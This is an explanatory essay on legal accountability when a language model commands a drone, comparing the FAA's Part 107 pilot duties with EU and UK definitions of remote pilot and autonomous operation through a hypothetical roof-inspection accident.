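# Who is accountable when a language model flies a drone: the remote pilot in command under American, European and British rules

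## Who answers for a drone flight, and where a language model enters

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Someone on the ground either flies it by radio or watches while software flies it along a route. Drone law took its idea of responsibility from crewed aviation, where one person, the pilot in command, answers for the flight. Part 107, the rule the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has applied to small drones since 2016, keeps this idea almost unchanged and requires every flight to have a "remote pilot in command". That person is directly responsible for the operation and has final authority over it (eCFR, *Remote pilot in command*, 2016). European and British law use the term "remote pilot" for the person who flies the drone, or who monitors its automatic flight and can intervene.

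Large language models came to drones some years after that. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a reply to whatever someone types. It can direct an aircraft because its reply can be computer code or a request that other software run a particular function. Language models appeal partly because there is a shortage of pilots. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, cite FAA figures from March 2025 of more than a million registered drones in the United States and 427,335 certified remote pilots, and they hope language models will let one pilot handle more aircraft. But the pilot whom the rules hold responsible may then no longer choose the height, the route or when to turn.

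In a hypothetical case, a qualified pilot asks a language model to inspect a warehouse roof with a drone. The model sends flight commands through a tool server, software that gives the model a list of drone functions, checks each call and passes it to the drone. The pilot stands by with a radio controller. During the inspection, the drone leaves its planned path and injures a bystander next door. The reason it left the path is unspecified for now.

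### From the request to the motors

The instruction "Inspect the roof" omits nearly everything a drone needs, including how high and how fast to fly, in what order to cover the surface, and what to do at the end. The clearest example of software filling these gaps is a system that Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built at the University of California, Irvine, and describe in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. Its tool server is called DroneServer.

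The person types a request into a host application, the program that runs the conversation. When a session opens, the host requests a list of functions from the tool server and receives the names, descriptions and settings of 98 of them, such as taking off, going to a location or landing. The host sends this list to the model along with the person's request. The model has no direct connection to the drone or the server. It can only write back to the host, and its reply may include a request to call one of the functions with particular numbers, such as a take-off to 20 metres. The host forwards that call to the server, returns the result to the model, and receives the next request. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished.

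So the model determines where the drone goes, in what order, and when to move on. Ramos Silva and Burke state that in their trials a script delivered one instruction at the start and the model issued every flight command after that.

The tool server, DroneServer, can reject a command before it reaches the aircraft. It checks, among other things, whether the caller has authority for the command, whether the height and speed are within bounds, and whether the destination lies inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. Some functions, such as cutting the motors, need a separate confirmation. These checks catch a command to climb to 5,000 metres but not a wrong destination inside the geofence. If whoever set up the roof inspection drew the fence to include the neighbour's yard, a command to fly there passes. The server can also introduce errors. Drone software measures altitude from several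 reference points, and Ramos Silva and Burke report five cases in their code where confusing these points turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground.

The autopilot, the firmware on the drone's own circuit board, sits below the server. It receives commands in MAVLink, the messaging standard that most open-source drones use, and turns them into motor speeds, correcting the aircraft's balance hundreds of times a second. The model is far slower. Median decision times ranged from about 0.6 to 3 seconds across the eleven models in the main trials. A language model also has no clock, so Ramos Silva and Burke had to give it a "wait" function. Without one, a model orders the take-off and the first leg back to back, and the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height. The autopilot keeps the aircraft steady while the model is working, and if the radio link fails it follows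 preset rules, such as hovering or returning to the launch point. Saying that a language model "flies" a drone therefore means that it commands the drone while the autopilot keeps it balanced.

### Three arrangements

The human can have a great deal of power over the flight or very little, depending on their place in the chain.

In a drafting arrangement, the model writes a plan and a human sends it. Yuan and colleagues built such a system for a fixed-wing cargo drone weighing up to 510 kilograms. When a pilot types a request to check all the forests within 5 kilometres of Purdue University, the model extracts a reference point, a thing to look for and a radius, and conventional planning software works from these. The pilot accepts the plan before requesting a route, accepts the route before requesting a detailed path, and then clicks to upload the path. In one demonstration, the pilot had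 not said how many drones to use, and the model assumed one. The pilot saw this on the screen and typed that there were five, correcting the error before takeoff.

A draft is much harder to review when it is code. A pilot can check a line on a map at a glance, but needs some programming skill to see what a page of code will do in the air, and a pilot who sends the code unread has approved it in form only. In *AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026), a model writes an entire mission program in a single attempt, including the navigation and the analysis of what the drone senses. Supplying the model with exact function descriptions, flight limits and information about the drone and its surroundings raised the success rate on the paper's analytical missions from 8% to 100%. That is a strong result for the software, but it does less to help the pilot review the program. Speed also makes review harder.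 *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, describes a system called TypeFly that restricts the model to a tiny drone language. TypeFly can therefore produce a program in under half a second, which is quick enough to replan during the mission but too quick for a pilot to read and approve each new plan.

In an override arrangement, the model sends the commands while a human holds an independent control. Ramos Silva and Burke flew their real aircraft this way, inside netted cages, with a safety pilot whose radio link to the drone bypassed the model and the server. The roof inspection also uses this arrangement. The pilot can intervene, but unless they are also reading the model's messages, the first sign of a bad command is the drone going the wrong way. In the emergency-stop tests at Irvine, the safety pilot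 used the radio to cut the motors and the drone fell. That is acceptable in a cage but a poor choice above a neighbour's yard. Steering the drone back is safer, but it takes longer and demands more skill.

Without a radio, the pilot can command the drone only through the model. The pilot can still type "stop", but the drone won't receive the command until the model has processed it and made the right function call. Ramos Silva and Burke measured median decision times of 14.5 to 35.3 seconds for models running on an ordinary laptop. The chat program can also fail altogether. In a simulated survey, they deliberately killed the controlling program mid-flight, and the drone continued along its route for 243 seconds with nothing attached to the server. They had designed it to do so because a drone that fell out of the sky whenever a connection dropped would be worse, but a pilot with no other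 control could only have watched for those four minutes.

Some designers want to remove human supervision. *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (2025) lists slow human thinking, limited attention and unreliable links among the weaknesses of systems that rely on an expert to adjust the plan in flight. It proposes instead a planner that assesses the drone's motion and revises its own plan. An owner could still keep a radio controller for such a drone, but the design doesn't depend on anyone holding it.

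### The five-level scale

Yuan and colleagues also proposed a scale for how much of the work the model does, running from "LLM-as-Parser" to "LLM-as-Autopilot" (LLM stands for large language model). At each step up the scale, the model takes over a job that other software did before.

| Level | Name | What the model produces | What remains outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM-as-Parser | Start, destination and places to visit | Route planning, path planning, control software, safety pilot |
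| 2 | LLM-as-Route-Planner | The order of the places to visit | Path planning, control software, safety pilot |
| 3 | LLM-as-Path-Planner | Detailed waypoints, including altitude | Control software, safety pilot |
| 4 | LLM-as-Executor | A complete trajectory with take-off, landing and mission manoeuvres | Safety pilot |
| 5 | LLM-as-Autopilot | The drone's actions, with explanations for a human | No routine task; a human may step in |

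Their own system is at Level 1, and in 2025 they judged that general-purpose models were not capable enough for a higher level. Ramos Silva and Burke place DroneServer, through which six different models have commanded real aircraft, at Level 4. Even at Level 5, the model would work through other software for maps, air traffic and flight control rather than move the control surfaces directly. When conditions became difficult, it would report to a supervising pilot and request help or hand over control.

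The scale and the three arrangements match only roughly. Drafting fits Levels 1 to 3 best, and Yuan and colleagues have the override arrangement in mind at Level 4. A drone that only the model can command looks most like Level 5, but the handover they imagine there requires some other control for the human to take up. A Level 5 drone whose pilot holds a working radio is still in an override arrangement. Conversely, a company could sell a drone whose only control is a chat box with a simple Level 1 parser. The level describes the model's share of the work, but accountability depends more on whether anyone can stop the drone, which the level does not show.

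The Law Commission of England and Wales (2026) explains in *Aviation Autonomy*, its review for the government, that British law already treats a drone operation as autonomous only when the remote pilot cannot intervene. Someone who oversees an automatic flight and can change its course at any time is still the remote pilot, however little they do. Under that test, the pilot at the warehouse with a radio in hand is easy to classify, but a person who can only type to the model is harder to classify.

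### Pilot, operator and manufacturer

European law places duties on both the remote pilot and the operator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the operator in *Who is a drone operator* (2020) as the person or organisation that owns or rents the drone. Someone who buys a drone for weekend flying is both operator and pilot. When a company sells drone services and an employee flies the drone, the company is the operator and the employee is the remote pilot. If the warehouse pilot works for an inspection firm, both the firm and the pilot therefore have legal duties, apart from any question about the software.

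American rules focus on the remote pilot in command, but they do not assume that this person operates the controls. Rupprecht Law's *Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating* reproduces FAA guidance that separately lists the remote pilot in command, the person manipulating the controls, and the visual observer, who helps to watch the drone. Long before a language model could supply the commands, therefore, one person could be responsible for a flight while another operated the controls.

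The manufacturer designs or makes the product but has no part in running the flight, and its liability comes mainly from defects. A conventional drone may have one obvious company to look at, but a model-flown drone can combine an airframe from one maker, open-source autopilot firmware, a tool server from a university laboratory and a language model that a fourth organisation runs on its own computers. Any of these could have caused the roof inspection to go wrong, and the pilot may be unable to find out which. The Law Commission thinks litigation may focus more on designers and manufacturers as aviation becomes more automated, and it wants a general review of the law on their liability in light of AI.

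### Three kinds of accountability

"Who is accountable?" can mean at least three things after an injury like the one next door, and the answers may be different people.

One is accountability to the aviation regulator, which looks at whether someone broke the flight rules, even if no one was hurt. The FAA says it can fine people up to $75,000 per violation for unsafe or unauthorised flying, and it can suspend or revoke a pilot's licence. It can also fine unlicensed people or their company. The agency may instead send only a warning notice or a letter of correction, according to sUAS News' *70 FAA Enforcement Actions Against Drone Pilots Revealed [2012-2020]* (2024).

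Criminal liability for breaking aviation rules differs between countries. According to sUAS News, an American pilot cannot be jailed just for breaking an FAA regulation; the prosecutor needs a criminal statute. In Britain, breaching aviation safety requirements can itself be a crime under Article 265 of the Air Navigation Order 2016. The Law Commission notes that prosecutions are rare and considers the article needlessly complicated, especially in its defences.

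The injured bystander is likely to care most about damages, the money a court can order someone to pay, but flight rules do not settle who owes them. Someone asked the FAA whether a remote pilot in command and the public agency she served would get any relief from potential liability when a contractor operates a government-owned drone. The FAA replied that "As far as the flight rules are concerned", the pilot is responsible, and it did not say who would compensate a victim. A claim for damages may rest on negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or on a product defect, or it may require no fault. Under British law the owner of an aircraft, or a party that leases it long term, is strictly liable for damage to third parties on the ground, so a company that owns the drone can owe the bystander money even if its pilot did everything right.

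## The American small-drone rule, Part 107

Part 107 applies to civil drones weighing less than 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms) with everything on board. It covers the warehouse inspection but not recreational flights that follow a separate statute. Autonomy Global's *FAA Leaders Tell XPONENTIAL 2026* (2026) reports that an FAA official told XPONENTIAL, a drone industry conference, that drones made 38 million flights in American airspace in 2024, more than 16 million of them commercial flights under Part 107.

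The FAA generally does not certify the airworthiness of these drones, so a firm can connect a language model to one without asking the agency to examine the software. The pilot has to check the equipment instead. In the preamble explaining the rule (Federal Register, 2016), the FAA encouraged industry bodies to write voluntary standards for small drones, but said these would not relieve the pilot of checking the drone before each flight.

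The FAA's first draft of Part 107 had an "operator", the person who manipulates the flight controls, but no remote pilot in command. The University of North Dakota's aerospace school pointed out that on some drones several crew members or sensor stations could affect the flight path, and asked for one person to have final authority. The FAA agreed, as the extracts on Rupprecht Law's site show, and created the remote pilot in command with students and extra crew in mind.

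### The five paragraphs of § 107.19

The pilot's main duties are in § 107.19. Paragraph (a) requires a remote pilot in command to be designated before or during every flight. A second pilot can take over in the air by saying so, as long as both pilots hold certificates and can see the drone.

Nobody can designate a language model as remote pilot in command, because the role requires a certificate that a model cannot get. Under eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the government's online text of the rule, applicants must be at least 16, understand English and show aeronautical knowledge, usually by passing a test. A language model might pass the test, but it cannot meet the age requirement. If the model reports in mid-flight that it needs help, as Yuan and colleagues imagine at Level 5 of their scale, legal command does not change hands, because the human already holds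 it.

Paragraph (b) makes the pilot directly responsible for the operation and gives the pilot final authority over it. Jonathan Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer, compares the position to standing in a big city's sewer while everyone else's rubbish flows down. In Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.19 Remote pilot in command*, he advises pilots to be careful about whom they fly with. Paragraph (b) has no exception for software, so a pilot who flies with a language model should presumably be just as careful. Final authority gives the pilot the legal right to overrule anyone else in the operation, but it doesn't ensure that the drone will respond to the pilot's commands.

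Paragraph (c) requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property if control is lost "for any reason". The FAA considered requiring geofences or flight termination systems but decided against both, so each pilot chooses the precautions. Its examples are mostly low-tech, such as asking residents to stay indoors, using trees or netting as a barrier, and posting staff to keep passers-by out. A commenter from North Carolina State University called the duty unrealistic because the FAA required no equipment to stop a drone flying away. The agency conceded that nobody can prevent every hazard but held that pilots must do everything possible to minimise the harm.

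It is unclear whether a bad command from a model counts as a loss of control. The FAA's examples are a disrupted data link and a mechanical failure. A drone that flies to the wrong place because the model sent it there has neither problem, and its autopilot is working correctly. But "for any reason" is broad, and a pilot who can neither predict nor redirect the drone has lost control of it in the ordinary sense. A careful pilot would plan for bad commands either way, because the danger to people nearby is the same.

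The doubt also matters less because paragraph (d) says the pilot must ensure that the operation complies with all applicable FAA regulations. These include a speed limit of 100 miles per hour, a height limit of 400 feet (with an allowance near tall structures) and a duty to give way to all other aircraft. Under § 107.39, a drone may not fly over anyone outside the operation unless that person is under cover or in a stationary vehicle, or the drone qualifies for a special category for flight over people. The words "must ensure" apply regardless of who chose the command. If the model sends an ordinary drone over the neighbour while the neighbour is standing in the open, the pilot has failed to ensure compliance, even if they typed only "Inspect the roof".

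Under § 107.9, the pilot must also report the accident to the FAA within ten days if it caused serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. The company that supplied the model has no such duty under Part 107, although it may hold the only complete record of what the model did.

Paragraph (e) requires the pilot to be able to direct the drone to ensure compliance. This is the hardest paragraph to satisfy when a language model flies the drone, and its history shows what the FAA meant by it.

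### What the FAA decided about automation in 2016

Public comments on automated flight ranged from opposition to enthusiasm. The Air Line Pilots Association was generally against it. The U.S. Hang Gliding & Paragliding Association, whose members fly low and slowly, objected unless someone could immediately take control and redirect the drone. One individual argued that a computer's rapid corrections could make automated flight safer than manual flight. The Property Drone Consortium wanted drones that could fly without the pilot's intervention, as long as the pilot could still take over at any time.

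The FAA adopted a position close to the consortium's. It allowed automated flight because of its uses in farming, photography and search and rescue, provided the pilot could still direct the drone. It set this condition because in 2016 it had too little data to show that a drone's equipment could detect nearby aircraft well enough to replace a human who could see and avoid them. A drone following its programme might therefore fail to give way to a helicopter that entered the area. The FAA also stressed the duty to keep the drone away from people on the ground.

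The FAA wrote that during automated flight the pilot must be able to change the drone's route or altitude or command it to land immediately, either with manual controls or "through commands using automation". It listed some commands that would be enough to avoid a hazard: climb, descend, land now, go to a new waypoint, circle, or return home.

The FAA's *AC 107-2A* (2021), an advisory circular that explains how to comply with the rule, keeps this passage almost unchanged. The main difference is that it calls such flights "automated", while the 2016 circular called them "autonomous". The new word is better because the pilot can still intervene.

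Both documents allow for a drone that loses its control link and continues its programmed mission or returns home. The pilot's ability to direct the drone therefore doesn't have to survive every radio failure, and the precautions under paragraph (c) cover the times when it doesn't. But the FAA was describing an operation in which the pilot enters a flight plan and the control station sends it to the autopilot, so a pilot who lost the link would still know where the drone was going. If a model has been choosing waypoints during the flight, the drone may be following an instruction that the pilot has never seen. Under the FAA's reasoning, a drone that flies on after its controlling program stops running, as in Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated survey, would not automatically put the pilot in violation. The agency does expect the pilot to have a contingency plan for a broken link, though, and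 that is hard to make without knowing where the drone is headed.

The FAA did not discuss software that plans the route during flight. But paragraph (e) does not limit automation to fixed plans, so a model may choose waypoints in flight as long as the pilot can still direct the aircraft.

### Whether the model can be the "person" at the controls

Under § 107.12, "the person manipulating the flight controls" can be a certificated pilot, or someone without a certificate, such as a student, if a remote pilot in command directly supervises them and can immediately take direct control. A language model might seem to fit the student's role, steering while the pilot supervises.

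The definitions rule out a language model as remote pilot in command. The FAA's regulations define a "person" as an individual, firm, corporation, government body or similar entity, or a representative such as a trustee, according to the text reproduced by Angle of Attack, a flight-training company. Software is not on the list. The statute behind the certificate requirement is narrower, because it defines an "airman" as an individual who commands or helps to navigate an aircraft.

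The FAA's reason for exempting students from certification doesn't fit a model either. The agency explained that a closely supervised student needs no certificate because the supervisor exercises the judgement normally expected of a pilot and could fly the aircraft alone. When a model sets the height, the speed and the order of the inspection, it takes over much of that judgement. A pilot who watches the drone but doesn't keep track of the model's choices supervises much less than the FAA assumed.

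A company counts as a person, so an AI company that runs the model on its own computers might be the one manipulating the flight controls. But § 107.31 requires the person at the controls to be able to see the drone with eyes unaided by anything except corrective lenses. A company cannot see, and its staff may be a thousand miles away. The FAA's explanation of the rule contains no sign that the agency had software suppliers in mind.

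The more natural reading is that the model is equipment and the human pilot manipulates the controls by using it. Part 107 defines a control station as an interface that the remote pilot uses to control the flight path, and a chat window can be such an interface. The "small unmanned aircraft system" includes the components that control the aircraft, so it can include the model and the tool server. But the definition of that system covers only elements "required for the safe and efficient operation" of the drone, and a pilot might argue that the drone does not require a language model because it flies well by radio. That argument would be weak for a flight in which the model issued every command.

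If the model is treated as equipment, the pilot's duties under § 107.15 cover it too. The pilot must check before each flight that the whole system is in a condition for safe operation, and nobody may continue a flight once they know, or have reason to know, that it no longer is. A pilot who sees the model send two strange commands and lets it continue would struggle to blame the software.

### When the pilot's order has to pass through the model

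Suppose the pilot's only control is a chat window. They see the drone drifting towards the neighbour's yard and type "land now". Does this pilot have the ability to direct the drone?

The rule's wording gives some support for answering yes. The FAA accepts commands that use automation and specifies no device or time limit. On an ordinary drone, software already converts the pilot's inputs into motor commands. If a typed order reliably produces a landing command within a second, typing it is much like pressing a "land" button.

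But other parts of the 2016 preamble support the opposite view. Several groups asked the FAA to let a chain of visual observers extend the distance a drone could fly from its pilot. The agency refused because an observer would have to describe each hazard and the pilot would have to work out a manoeuvre from the description without seeing the hazard, and this delay could create new dangers. It did allow certificated pilots to hand a flight over to one another, because the pilot taking over can control the drone directly. A pilot who can only type to a model can see the hazard, but has to describe what they want and wait for the model to turn the description into a flight command. The passage is about line of sight, so it doesn't settle the question, but the FAA's concern about relayed information applies just as well to relayed orders.

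The student exception is a closer comparison. A supervising pilot can't rely on telling the student what to do, even though most students would obey. The pilot must be able to take direct control immediately. AC 107-2A suggests using a second control station that overrides the student's, standing close enough to take the controls, or having an automated function that immediately puts the drone into a safe mode such as a hover or a return home. It would be strange for the FAA to require this backup for an obedient student but let a pilot direct a language model through a chat window without one. Still, § 107.12 requires the ability to "immediately take direct control", while § 107.19(e) requires only the "ability to direct", and a lawyer for the pilot would emphasize that difference.

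How much the delay matters depends on the model and the distance to the nearest person. At 5 metres per second, a drone covers 3 to 15 metres during the median decision times that Ramos Silva and Burke measured in their main trials. With the slow models they ran on a laptop, it would cover roughly 70 to 175 metres. A pilot could accept the shorter delays over an empty field, but even those are a problem for an order to land immediately beside an occupied yard.

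The model can also receive an order promptly but carry it out wrongly. If the pilot says "come back from the fence", the model has to work out which fence, how far back and by what route. A fixed command such as "land now" carries less risk, particularly if the host program recognises it and sends it straight to the tool server. The order then no longer depends on the model, and the case for compliance is much stronger.

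Refusal is harder to assess, because drones with no language model can refuse orders too. A geofence may stop a pilot from crossing a boundary, and the FAA has never treated geofences as unlawful for that reason. When it considered making them compulsory, however, it thought the pilot would need an override. Section 107.21 lets the pilot break any rule in Part 107 as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and the FAA warned that a geofence without an override could impair a safe response. The same concern applies to a tool server that rejects an emergency climb above its height limit, or a model that refuses a landing as unsafe. Even if the model's assessment is correct, § 107.21 gives the pilot the power to break the rules, and the pilot cannot use that power without a way to override the refusal.

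A chat window alone probably fails paragraph (e) wherever people or other aircraft could be close. The argument for compliance is stronger with a fast model, a tested set of fixed commands and a large empty area. Adding a separate landing or return-home button that works without the model removes most of the difficulty, and is easier than arguing about the legal meaning of "direct".

### Checking and watching a drone whose commands someone else chose

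Section 107.49 requires the pilot to assess the site before take-off, including the weather, the airspace, and the location of people and property nearby. The FAA intended this to let the pilot plan the operation, and any precautions, around what they found. The agency generally lets the pilot choose how to make the assessment, so a pilot may use a model to gather the weather and airspace restrictions, but the pilot is still the one who must assess the site.

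The same section requires the pilot to brief everyone directly participating in the flight on hazards and emergency procedures. A model is not a person, so the pilot has no legal duty to brief it. In practice, the prompt serves as the model's briefing. If the pilot knows that the neighbour is gardening but leaves this out of the prompt, the pilot could still comply with the briefing rule, but the model may have no way of taking the neighbour into account.

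Inspecting the equipment is also harder. The FAA guidance in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.49 Preflight familiarization, inspection, and actions for aircraft operation* recommends inspecting the entire system, including rechecking the controls at low altitude. If a control surface doesn't respond correctly to the control station, the pilot is not allowed to fly. This is a good way to find a broken servo, but it is less useful for checking a language model, which may respond correctly to "stop" during the check and differently ten minutes later, after a long exchange about the roof. A company that hosts a model can also change it between flights. A sensible pilot would still test the stop command at low altitude with nobody near, but one success is weak evidence that the model will respond correctly later.

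During the flight, § 107.31 requires the pilot to be able to see the drone well enough to know where it is and which way it is heading, to watch for other aircraft, and to judge whether it endangers anyone. Neither a live video feed, whatever its quality, nor the model's analysis of the drone's images can replace the pilot's eyes. The FAA gives the example of a roof inspection, in which a pilot on the ground may briefly lose sight of the drone at the farthest point of the roof. The agency refused to set a specific time limit for this. The pilot may also glance down at the control station.

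A pilot working alone would struggle to watch both the drone and the model well. The earliest warning of a bad command is in the model's messages, but the pilot is supposed to be watching the sky. Reading each proposed waypoint, comparing it with the site and deciding whether to stop it takes more than a glance. Section 107.31 allows a visual observer to watch the drone while the pilot reads, as long as the pilot could also see it. But the observer then has to describe any danger aloud, which brings back some of the delay that worried the FAA.

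Without an FAA waiver, the firm can't solve its staffing problem by giving one pilot several model-flown drones. Section 107.35 limits a pilot to one aircraft at a time, and the FAA stated in 2016 and 2021 that automation makes no difference. The limit again applies to a "person," so one language model could command five drones around the warehouse at once without breaking § 107.35, provided that each drone had its own pilot.

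Section 107.23 forbids anyone to operate a drone in a careless or reckless manner that endangers life or property. If a language model chose the commands, the pilot's carelessness would have to lie in their own conduct, such as sending code to the drone without reading it, drawing the geofence to include the neighbour's yard, looking at a phone while the model worked, or being slow to intervene after the drone turned the wrong way. A pilot who did none of these things has a decent defence against a charge of carelessness. That defence is weaker under § 107.19(d), which requires the pilot to ensure compliance and does not mention fault.

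The inspection firm can also face enforcement, because section 107.23 begins "No person may" and a corporation is a person. Since January 2026, FAA policy has required enforcement action against all drone operations that endanger the public, according to the American Association of Airport Executives alert *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions*.

### What the FAA has published since

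The FAA appears to have issued no interpretation, waiver or guidance in 2025 or 2026 on a language model commanding a drone under Part 107, although an individual letter or waiver could have gone unnoticed. Autonomy Global's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI* explains that a June 2025 executive order directs the FAA to begin using AI tools for a different purpose, to help review drone waiver applications.

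The closest recent document is the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), which covers drones along with other aircraft. It offers principles and vocabulary but does not change Part 107. One principle is that "Automation is a tool, not a person", and the FAA wants designers to avoid the words "teaming" and "assistant" because they give pilots a false idea of what the system can do. This supports the view that the model is equipment.

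The framework sorts automation by task into four categories:

| Category | What the automation does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps with the task | Performs the task |
| Supervised | Performs the task | Monitors it and can take over |
| Alternative | Performs the task unsupervised in some conditions | Performs it in the other conditions |
| Autonomous | Performs the task in all conditions | Has no means of performing it |

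The FAA reasons that an autonomous system must reliably behave appropriately in every possible condition because nobody can intervene. With supervised automation, the pilot must instead understand the system well enough to predict its behaviour in time to act. The pilot at the warehouse needs that understanding but may not have it when the system is a language model.

The FAA's earlier *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* deals more directly with accountability. Under the roadmap's approach, AI can do the work of an autopilot, but it cannot be a copilot and is not accountable for anything. Those who design and maintain it are accountable, unless the law has placed the responsibility elsewhere. The roadmap also describes responsibility as moving from the human operator to the designer when automation takes over a task.

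Section 107.19, however, is law, and it makes the pilot responsible for the whole operation, no matter how much of the work is automated. The roadmap also assumes that a designer will demonstrate the system's safety before anyone relies on it. With a certified aircraft, the pilot accepts responsibility for a machine that engineers and regulators have already examined. A Part 107 pilot using a language model accepts the same responsibility without that examination. According to the roadmap, the usual methods of demonstrating safety, which rely on a designer who can explain every part of the design, do not transfer easily to AI. The draft of Part 108 went to a White House office for review in July 2026, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, but the rule would not change the pilot's position for an inspection within the pilot's sight.

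### The roof inspection under Part 107

In the drafting arrangement, the model writes a route and the pilot checks and uploads it. This is almost exactly the automated operation that the FAA had in mind in 2016, except that software drafted the plan. The pilot still needs a way to change the route or land. If the route on the map crossed the neighbour's yard, the pilot could have seen that before take-off, and it is fair as well as lawful to hold them responsible. It is less comfortable to hold them responsible for an error in line 140 of code they can't read, but their legal position is the same. A pilot who can't read the code should ask for a map or a simulation of the flight, or not upload it.

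In the override arrangement, the pilot's radio at least formally satisfies paragraph (e), and the FAA's framework would call this supervised automation. Whether the pilot can intervene in time depends on the drone's speed and its distance from the yard. If the drone is flying at 5 metres per second and the yard begins 10 metres from its path, the pilot has two seconds to notice the turn, realise that it is wrong and move the stick. A slower drone and a wider margin would give the pilot more time, and netting or a request to the neighbour to stay indoors would reduce the harm if the pilot reacted too late. Paragraph (c) therefore matters more here than the radio does. If the drone passed over the neighbour, the flight could still be found to have broken § 107.39, but a pilot who had taken these precautions and reacted promptly would have a strong defence against a charge of carelessness. Relying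 on the radio alone, with the yard two seconds away, would leave the pilot without a strong defence to that charge.

A pilot with only a chat window was probably in breach from take-off, because paragraph (e) requires them to have the ability to direct the drone. The breach would exist even if the inspection went perfectly. The pilot can't excuse it by saying they were powerless, because being powerless is what violates the rule. Part 107 still treats them as the remote pilot, whereas under British law it would be an open question whether such a flight had a remote pilot at all.

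## The European open and specific categories

The European Union divides duties between the remote pilot and the operator, whereas Part 107 puts most of them on the pilot. It also requires more checks before riskier flights. The main text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which has applied in every member state since 31 December 2020.

The regulation sorts flights into three categories. Flights in the open category need no prior permission or declaration, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within 120 metres of the ground, keep a safe distance from people and, with narrow exceptions, remain in the pilot's sight. A flight that breaks any of these limits moves into the specific category, where the operator usually needs an authorisation from a national aviation authority. The certified category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying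 passengers, and requires certificates for both the drone and its operator. The warehouse inspection belongs in the open or specific category, depending on the drone, how close the neighbour is, and whether a human can intervene.

### Who counts as a remote pilot

Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, defines a remote pilot as a natural person (a human being, not a company) responsible for conducting the flight safely. The pilot does this either by operating the controls or, when the drone flies automatically, by monitoring its course and "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". A language model therefore cannot be a remote pilot, and neither can the company that runs it.

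Article 2(17) of Regulation 2019/947 defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies without the remote pilot being able to intervene. The definition does not depend on who or what chose the commands. A drone is therefore remotely piloted even when a language model picks every waypoint, provided a human holds a working override. A drone with much simpler software that repeats a fixed route is operating autonomously if nobody can change the route.

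Britain inherited the same definition. The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* contrasts autonomous flight with automated flight, in which the drone follows pre-programmed instructions and the pilot can still intervene. A model that changes its plan in the air isn't following pre-programmed instructions in the ordinary sense, so a lawyer could argue that the flight is not merely automated. But that would not make the flight autonomous, because the definition of autonomous flight depends only on whether the pilot can intervene.

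A brief loss of control does not make a flight autonomous. EASA's early draft guidance, *UAS operations in the 'open' and 'specific' categories*, excluded from autonomous operation those phases in which the pilot loses the ability to intervene because an emergency procedure has started. The standard example is a drone that returns home after losing its radio link. It is less clear what happens if a chat program is the only control and the program crashes while the drone continues its survey, as in Ramos Silva and Burke's simulation. The operator could argue that continuing the route was the planned emergency procedure, but this argument is weaker if the operator never planned for the program to fail.

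The definitions also set no maximum delay for intervening, so it is unclear whether a pilot who types "stop" and waits 15 seconds meets the requirement. "At any time" suggests that the control has to work throughout the flight, and a chat window does not meet that standard while the model is busy with something else.

The definitions also do not require the pilot to be paying attention. Someone who holds a working radio but is looking at their phone can still intervene and is still the remote pilot. The regulation deals with inattention through the pilot's duties.

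### The pilot's and operator's duties in the open category

Under point UAS.OPEN.050 of the regulation's annex, the operator must develop procedures suited to the flight and its risks, designate a remote pilot for each flight, and make sure that everyone with a task is competent and knows the manufacturer's instructions. It must also give them current information about restricted zones. The EASA guidance *UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions* accepts that an operator who is also the pilot doesn't need written procedures and can use the ones in the manufacturer's instructions. Those instructions may be little help if the manufacturer never expected a language model to fly the drone.

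The pilot's duties are in UAS.OPEN.060. Before take-off, the pilot must check the restricted zones, look for obstacles and (except with the lightest drones) uninvolved people, and make sure that the drone can complete the flight safely. During the flight, the pilot must:

- keep the drone in sight and scan the surrounding airspace;
- stop the flight if it endangers other aircraft, people, animals, the environment or property;
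- be able to maintain control, except when the link is lost;
- follow the manufacturer's instructions and any procedures the operator has supplied.

Dividing the duties makes it easier to hold the inspection firm responsible for its own mistakes. If the firm chose the model, mistakenly drew the geofence around the neighbour's yard, and sent an employee out with no procedure for taking over, it has probably failed to develop adequate procedures, whatever the employee did. Under Part 107, the FAA would more likely have to show that the firm operated carelessly.

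The regulation does not excuse a pilot whose employer wrote bad procedures. If the firm tells pilots to let the model finish before they intervene, and the drone is heading for the neighbour, the pilot still has a duty to stop the flight.

The duty to follow the manufacturer's instructions also creates difficulties. If the manual allows control only through the maker's own app, connecting a tool server may put the pilot in breach even if the model makes no mistake. If the manual allows third-party software, the pilot must still follow the manual's limits, such as those on wind and speed.

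European pilots also have to learn about automation. The theory syllabus that EASA recommends for basic training includes automatic flight modes, override and manual intervention. Pilots who want to fly closer to people in subcategory A2, described below, must also complete practical training, which they organise and declare themselves. EASA expects them to show proficiency with each automated feature, and its list of skills to consider includes retaking manual control when automation makes the situation dangerous. The warehouse pilot needs this skill, but a pilot can learn more in a few practice flights about a return-home button, which does the same thing every time, than about a language model.

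### Why an open-category pilot must be able to take over

EASA states in the same guidance that the open category does not allow autonomous operations. The pilot "must be able to take control" of the drone at any time, except when the link is lost or when the drone is a free-flying model that nobody controls from the ground. The regulation supports this reading, because it requires operators in the open category to designate a remote pilot for every flight, while the corresponding rule for the specific category includes an alternative for autonomous operations.

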